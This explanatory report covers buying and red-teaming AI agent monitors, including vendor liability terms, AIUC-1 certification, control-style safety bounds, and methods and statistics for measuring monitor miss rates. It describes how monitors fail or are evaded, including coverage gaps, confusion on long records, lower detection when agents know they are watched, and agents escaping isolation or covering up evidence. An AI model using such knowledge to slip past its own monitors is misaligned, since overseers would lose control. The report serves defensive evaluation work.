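Apollo Research caps its liability at the fees "paid or payable", excludes liability for lost or corrupted data, and makes customers responsible for their own backups. Its *Watcher is now self-serve* announced that Watcher was free and told developers, "You can have confidence in your guardrails." For a developer who pays nothing, the cap is zero, except for liabilities that English law doesn't allow a company to limit. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

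None of these standard terms includes a minimum detection rate. Apollo Research also rules out any commitment on uptime, and Anthropic doesn't warrant uninterrupted service. A buyer therefore needs to know what the agent does when the monitor is unavailable. Claude Code, for example, refuses the action.

The terms also make customers responsible for much of the oversight. Anthropic requires customers to decide where human review is appropriate. Apollo Research says that its service does not replace human judgement and that customers should review its outputs before relying on them. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a section on "dots and related agentic features" requires users to provide oversight suited to the task, including by reviewing the agent's actions. The terms cover Codex in a different section, so it isn't clear whether this duty applies to it. Companies buy monitors largely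 because their staff can't review every action, but if an action goes wrong, a vendor could use terms like these to argue that the customer should have reviewed it.

#### Permission to test

OpenAI's 2025 agreement may have barred customers from measuring the miss rate independently. It prohibited them from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for testing, and trying to get a harmful action past Auto-review might well count as bypassing. A customer who broke this rule also lost the agreement's protection against claims for indirect damages.

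Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit reverse engineering and building a competing product, and they incorporate a separate usage policy that a tester would also need to follow. Apollo Research's terms prohibit reverse engineering, interfering with the service and circumventing the security of its networks. Neither set of terms specifically forbids a customer from staging a deletion in its own test environment to check whether the monitor catches it. It would still be sensible to get the vendor's written permission before trying anything more aggressive.

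### Certificates and insurance

A customer who can't recover losses from the vendor might insure against them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which could create a conflict of interest if AIUC certified an Anthropic product.

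*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) presents the associated standard, AIUC-1, as a framework for securing AI agents. It applies to a specific AI system or product and covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and governance, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*. Certification involves red-teaming every quarter, which is more frequent than many audits. But auto mode's rules and default model both changed within a few months of its launch, so even quarterly results can be out of date.

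ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

This policy insures an agent's actions rather than a monitor's failure to catch them. The difference may not matter to a customer whose agent is insured, because the insurer might pay for a covered loss whether or not a monitor should have stopped it. But a company that buys a separate monitor for an uninsured agent gets no such protection. A certificate for an agent tested without a monitor is also no evidence that the monitor works.

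Before relying on either, a buyer should ask whether the testers ran the agent and monitor together, which versions they used, and how many attacks succeeded. The buyer should also ask whether changing the settings, such as by letting more commands skip review, would invalidate the cover. AIUC gains business when more products qualify for certificates, but if it bears part of the insured losses, it also has a reason to keep the tests demanding.

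### What a control-style claim would need

A control researcher would want a different kind of statement, such as this invented example: "Over the next 90 days, an agent that runs on this model, knows the monitor's rules and chooses when to act has less than a 0.1% chance of sending customer records outside the company." The 0.1% matches CeSIA's example target. The statement includes an adversary and a bound on the probability of harm. To be useful, it would also need evidence for the bound and a list of conditions under which the bound no longer holds.

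The vendors don't specify an adversary in this sense when they report measured rates. The rates come from test sets, mostly of accidents and attacks by outsiders, and OpenAI expressly excludes scheming from what Auto-review is meant to handle. A miss rate also doesn't limit harm, which depends on how many attempts the agent makes and how much damage each one does. The contracts set a firm upper limit on what the vendor pays, but not on the harm.

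A company would find it very hard to support such a bound with tests of a monitor alone. If the agent could make 1,000 independent attempts in the 90 days, each could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success to keep the total chance of success below 0.1%. By the 3/n rule used for the Trajectory Labs results, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent tests with no misses. The company would need fewer tests if it shut the agent down after its first serious attempt, but the monitor would still have to catch that attempt at least 99.9% of the time.

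The conditions that void the claim would include a new model for the agent or the monitor, a change to the rules, and a newly connected tool. Vendors already publish some of the information a company would need to write these conditions. Anthropic, for example, gives the exact versions of Claude Code and Codex that Trajectory Labs tested.

A company can get closest to a claim of this kind by relying on an enforced limit for one specific harm. An agent that handles customer records can't send them out over the network, whatever it intends, if it has no network connection and the isolation holds. The company would then need to test the isolation, which is more manageable than testing a monitor's judgement on every possible upload. It would have to test the product it uses, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 2 of 240 attack effects still occurred with network isolation on, both in the same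 product. The claim would also have to state how skilled the agent is at hacking, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident began by escaping their isolation.

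## How could a monitor-agent product be red-teamed?

Testers can red-team a monitor-agent product by trying to get dangerous actions past it and counting how many get through. The clearest public example is a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's auto mode. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) is Apollo's own account of the pilot, which was its first campaign against another company's monitor. A customer or auditor could copy much of the method but would need to change some parts.

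### The pilot on auto mode

Apollo's testers inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's monitor would block them. They also ran existing benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, and a more interactive test that Apollo calls "dynamic off-policy control red-teaming". "Off-policy" usually means that the harmful actions don't come from the agent's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic describes three datasets, covering broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats.

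The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor. Among the attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

That 2% matters more than it seems because it applies to a much larger group. If there were 1,000 unseen attacks and the old version missed 120, the new version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught, leaving 78 misses. The new misses cancel almost a third of the gain. If the old version had missed fewer than about 4% of attacks, the same rates of gain and loss would have made the monitor worse.

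Chance may explain some of the change. When Yang and colleagues tested auto mode's monitor repeatedly on the same actions, its miss rate varied widely between runs. Even an unchanged monitor would therefore catch some of its earlier misses on a second attempt. Testers can allow for this by also running the old version twice, but neither company reports that Apollo did so.

The companies also don't give the number of attacks or the false-alarm rate before and after the fixes. Without the false-alarm rates, outsiders can't rule out that the new version catches more attacks partly because it blocks more of everything.

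### Four lessons from the pilot

Apollo came away with four design problems for makers of monitors. Each one also affects how a tester should write and score the cases.

A monitor can step in when an agent makes a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks a lot of work that would never have done harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to block. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes the team's old branches, and the monitor allows the script but blocks the command that runs it. The branches are safe, but a test that scored each action separately would count the allowed script as a miss.

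Apollo asks what it means for a user to authorise an action, especially in tasks that run for hours or days. The monitor needs the user's informed consent but shouldn't keep interrupting to get it. A test therefore needs long sessions in which the user gave permission much earlier, or for something slightly different from what the agent is now doing.

To recognize trust boundaries, the monitor has to tell public destinations from private ones, development systems from live ones, and secret data from data that is merely confidential. A general test set won't include a customer's servers and naming conventions, so the customer has to add them.

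Giving a monitor more context helps it decide, but also increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection. Long records can also confuse it. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened sessions from a simulated bank-transfer task. Once the records passed 30,000 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), standard monitors gave higher suspicion scores to harmless sessions than to malicious ones. A product that does well on short test cases could therefore fail on an agent that has been working for hours.

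Apollo plans to use what it learns from these campaigns to improve Watcher, the monitor it sells. UK AISI and the nonprofit METR, which don't sell monitors, have each found weaknesses in monitors that AI companies use internally.

### Name the adversary and its access

Anyone planning a test has to decide who is supposed to be attacking, because a result for one adversary says little about a stronger one. The main choices follow from the threats that vendors and control researchers consider:

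| Adversary | Knowledge and opportunities | How a tester could simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless agent | Has its normal tools and no wish to evade the monitor | Give the real agent ordinary tasks, including vague requests |
| Outsider | Can plant text that the agent will read, but can't see the user's request or the monitor's decisions | Prepare planted instructions in advance |
| Hostile agent | Sees the request, knows the monitor's rules and learns from each denial | Give a capable model a harmful side goal, the monitor's rules and several attempts |

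*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, which proposes monitor red-teaming as a standard workflow, found that detection drops substantially when agents know they are being monitored. A test that doesn't tell an agent meant to be hostile about the monitor will therefore overstate how well the product detects misbehavior.

How much access the testers themselves get is a separate choice. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually broad access. For three weeks in July and August, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitor prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Apollo Research goes further and argues that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

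Most customers won't get anything like that, but they can still read the source code OpenAI publishes for Auto-review and have Claude Code print the monitor rules in force. Testers who study these will probably find weak points faster than an attacker who hasn't seen them, so their results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary losses. The written plan should make that clear before anyone sees the results.

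### Test the actions the monitor never sees

The OpenAI exercise focused on how much agent activity the company monitors and whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents.

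Coverage matters for a test because dangerous actions in unmonitored traffic are missed too. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the dangerous actions it checks, and dangerous actions are spread evenly over all traffic. The overall miss rate is then 1 − coverage × 0.9, which is about 11% at 99.2% coverage, 15% at 94% and 33% at 75%. The real rate would be higher if dangerous actions were more common in the unmonitored traffic.

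A customer can measure coverage without attacking anything:

1. List the ways the agent can act, such as editing files, running commands, calling connected tools and delegating to subagents.
2. Have the agent take one harmless, recognisable action of each kind, under the same rules and exceptions that staff really use.
3. Compare the monitor's log with an independent record, for example from the operating system or the server.
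4. For each action missing from the monitor's log, work out how much damage a harmful action of that kind could do.

The independent record should be stored where the agent can't write to it. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Testers should also cut the connection to the monitor and see whether the agent keeps acting. Claude Code is supposed to refuse the action in that case, and a customer can check this in minutes. Testers should test the sandbox too, because under Auto-review it's the only safeguard on most actions.

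The final score should be based on what happened to the systems. For the old branches, testers would check whether they still exist on a copy of the team's server after the agent finishes. This counts damage the monitor never saw, and credits the product when a sandbox or a fixed rule prevented the harm.

### Use the agent's own actions

The most relevant test cases are dangerous actions that the deployed agent has attempted. A company can look for them in its logs, starting with actions that staff refused or later had to undo. It can also give the agent vague tasks in a disposable copy of the company's systems and see where the agent oversteps.

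A replayed action can't show what the agent would have done after a denial, so some sessions need to be live. Live sessions also keep each action in its original context. This matters for any product in which a model reviews its own earlier turns, because models may judge actions more leniently when they appear as their own.

Real cases are scarce, though. Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions for its March test, and a smaller company may find only a few, so testers can supplement real cases with failures they insert themselves. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes a library of more than 40 failure types, based on real incidents and on theoretical concerns such as scheming. The firm inserts these failures into real coding sessions. A tester should report results on real and inserted failures separately, since Anthropic's monitor did much better on synthetic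 leaks than on real overeager actions.

Somebody also has to decide which actions are dangerous. The cleanest method is to give the agent a legitimate main task and a forbidden side task, and write a program that checks whether the side task happened. This works for facts such as how many branches are left on a server, but not for judgments such as whether a vague message authorised their deletion.

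For harder cases, Apollo uses other AI models to label the data, which makes the test partly circular, as in its severity rankings. Giving those models far more computing time than a working monitor would get reduces the problem, but it can still distort comparisons. In its work on monitoring prompts, Apollo notes that a monitor will naturally seem worse without the scoring guide that the labelling models used. As a check, a customer could have people, preferably the systems' owners, label a random sample.

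### Hold some cases back

If the vendor will see any of the attacks, the tester should split the cases into two sets before the first run, one for the vendor to learn from and one to keep secret for the retest. The cases should be split by scenario, not by individual action. Otherwise, versions of the same deletion could end up in both sets, and a fix for that deletion would look like general improvement.

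The secret cases lose much of their value once the vendor has seen them or received detailed feedback on them. A customer that plans yearly tests therefore needs new cases each year. It can keep the old ones to check that an update hasn't undone earlier fixes.

### Fix the false-alarm rate before comparing misses

To compare two products fairly, a tester should first run both on harmless actions from real work and adjust them to the same false-alarm rate. The tester needs matching rates to judge from each product's misses which one is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

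This is especially important for products that score severity, because Apollo Research found that a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Auto mode returns a decision instead of a score, so a tester can't set a threshold for it. But the tester could measure auto mode's false-alarm rate and set Watcher's threshold to give the same rate.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless actions. If a monitor raises 10 false alarms on 2,000 harmless actions, the estimated rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.9%. Harmless actions are easy to collect, and a busy team might produce 2,000 in a few days.

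### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a buyer wants to claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. The buyer needs that chance to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The monitor must therefore catch all of 299 dangerous actions. If the plan allows for some misses, the number rises quickly:

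| Misses allowed | Trials needed to claim a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a row before testing starts. Someone who runs 299 trials, sees one miss and then continues to 473 has given the monitor two chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

A monitor that is good enough to pass will still often fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. A tester who expects a miss rate that low should plan for more trials and allow a few misses.

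Today's products are unlikely to get that far. At the 7% to 17% miss rates Anthropic has published for auto mode, a tester would expect 21 to 51 misses in 299 trials. Estimating the miss rate is more useful than trying to prove it is tiny. If the true rate is around 10%, a tester needs about 385 independent cases to estimate it to within 3 percentage points.

Independent trials are hard to get because repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, as they did in the Trajectory Labs test. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With 30 scenarios, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones. Zero misses would then rule out miss rates above about 5%, instead of above 1%. Extra scenarios are usually a better use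 of money than extra runs.

The result also applies only to the kinds of action tested. A buyer who wants the same claim for deletions, data leaks and changes to permissions needs 299 clean trials for each.

### Measure the errors that agent and monitor share

A tester can find out whether the monitor is weakest on the actions its agent tends to attempt. Suppose the tester prepares 400 forbidden actions and, for each, a task that might lead the agent to attempt it. The agent attempts 40. The tester then shows the monitor all 400 actions, and the monitor wrongly approves 20.

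If the two models' errors were independent, about 2 of those 20 would be among the 40 that the agent attempted. Suppose 8 are. The monitor then misses 5% of forbidden actions overall but 20% of those its agent attempts, a correlation of about 0.23 in the formula from Gorbett and colleagues. With only 40 attempts, the 20% is rough (the 95% interval is about 9% to 36%), but it still points to a problem that the overall rate doesn't show.

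The tester should then return to the 8 shared errors and give the monitor the facts a well-informed colleague would have known, such as who owns the branches. If the monitor now blocks the actions, the company needs to supply it with better information. If it still approves them, trying a different model makes more sense.

### Include the people who receive the alerts

An after-the-fact monitor can prevent harm only if somebody acts on its alerts. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some of the flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that it catches subtle cases if employees notice only obvious ones.

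GovAI wants companies to report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. A customer can collect the same figures by placing synthetic incidents among the real alerts. If the monitor flags 90% of the synthetic incidents, the filters keep 80% of those flags, and the reviewers escalate 70% of what they see, the company catches about half (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%). Raising the monitor's flag rate from 90% to 95% would add less than 3 percentage points, but giving reviewers more rest might add more.

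The reviewers shouldn't know which alerts are tests, but someone with authority has to know, or the response to a fake data leak could shut down real systems. Timing also matters, because an alert that takes five minutes to resolve on a Tuesday morning may sit unread all weekend.

In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, sending human reviewers only the cases the monitor had already flagged raised detection by 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Testing the monitor or the reviewers alone may therefore give a poor idea of how well they work together.

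Red-teamers of a blocking monitor should test the user who gets an approval request after a denial. Some users may approve almost anything that lets the agent continue, and then a block only delays the damage.

### Repeat the test after updates

A test result applies only to the versions of the agent, monitor and settings that were tested. Rein and Kaufman's exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, and excluded changes already in progress. Apollo expects to run its campaigns periodically, when a developer ships a new version of a monitor or when the risk from the underlying models rises.

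New agents can also be harder to supervise, even if the monitor stays the same. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A miss rate measured on an older agent may therefore be too low for a newer one.

Repeating the whole test after every change would be expensive, so a company could run a fixed set of perhaps 100 cases each week and save the full test for a new model, new monitor instructions or a newly connected tool. The weekly set is too small to reveal a slight decline, but a jump from 10 misses to 25 would be a good reason to investigate, even if the vendor hasn't announced an update.

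### How realistic is a simulated adversary?

A model told to attack may behave differently from one with a harmful goal of its own. It may make only a half-hearted attempt, or lack the skill of a later model. METR (2026) lists two important limitations of its early work on how easily monitors can follow agents' behaviour: the tasks were few and lacked variety, and the researchers did little to draw out the best performance from either the agents or the monitors. A high catch rate in such a test may reflect a good monitor or a poor attacker.

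Apollo's attacks on auto mode were deliberately malicious, so the 7% figure could overstate the share of ordinary accidents that get through. It could also be far too low for a capable agent with months to prepare. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

Testers can partly address this by making the simulated attacker stronger in stages, with more knowledge, more attempts or a better model. The buyer can have some confidence in the result if the miss rate barely changes, but if it rises at every stage, the first figure mostly measured how hard the testers tried.

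### From flaws to risk

Finding flaws is easier than judging how much they matter. In March, METR (2026) reported on three weeks of red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

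Those findings are compatible, because a case for safety can rest on other safeguards and on evidence about how the model tends to behave, as well as on the monitor. A weakness in one part need not invalidate the whole case. But a list of flaws doesn't establish how much the case depends on each part, so somebody has to judge that.

A short list of flaws doesn't mean that few remain, since the testers may just have had little time. A company that can afford two teams could have them work separately and then compare their lists. If one finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8 and 4 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, which would leave 6 that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, so even a large overlap would be only mildly reassuring. No overlap at all would be alarming, since it would suggest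 that many flaws remain.

### Who should run the test, and who publishes it?

Vendors know their products best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside firms have conflicts of interest too. Apollo would benefit if Anthropic's auto mode looked imperfect, because it sells a monitor, Watcher, for the same agent. But it also has an interest in pleasing the AI companies it hopes to test next, and it depends on Anthropic as a supplier because Watcher's standard configuration uses a Claude model.

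Under its conflict-of-interest rules, Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in its evaluation. When Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation in January, it also set up a separate product team for agent monitoring. These measures deal well with payment by the tested company but do less about Apollo having its own product in the same market, so a buyer choosing between Watcher and auto mode should want a third party to run the comparison.

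METR and Redwood Research are better choices in that respect because they are nonprofits, but they still need the company's permission for inside access. A customer testing its own installation has less access but fewer conflicts of interest. It should get the vendor's written agreement first, since standard contracts may restrict this kind of testing. The agreement should also cover publication, because a vendor is more likely to allow it before seeing the results.

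In the OpenAI exercise, the testers' full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a shorter account, with some details redacted by OpenAI. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not evaluated that claim.

Keeping working attacks private is reasonable while other customers are exposed to them, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of trials, the false-alarm rate, the coverage or the versions tested. Testers can also state what the vendor removed. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. A buyer can ask for the same statement in any outside test that a vendor uses in its marketing.
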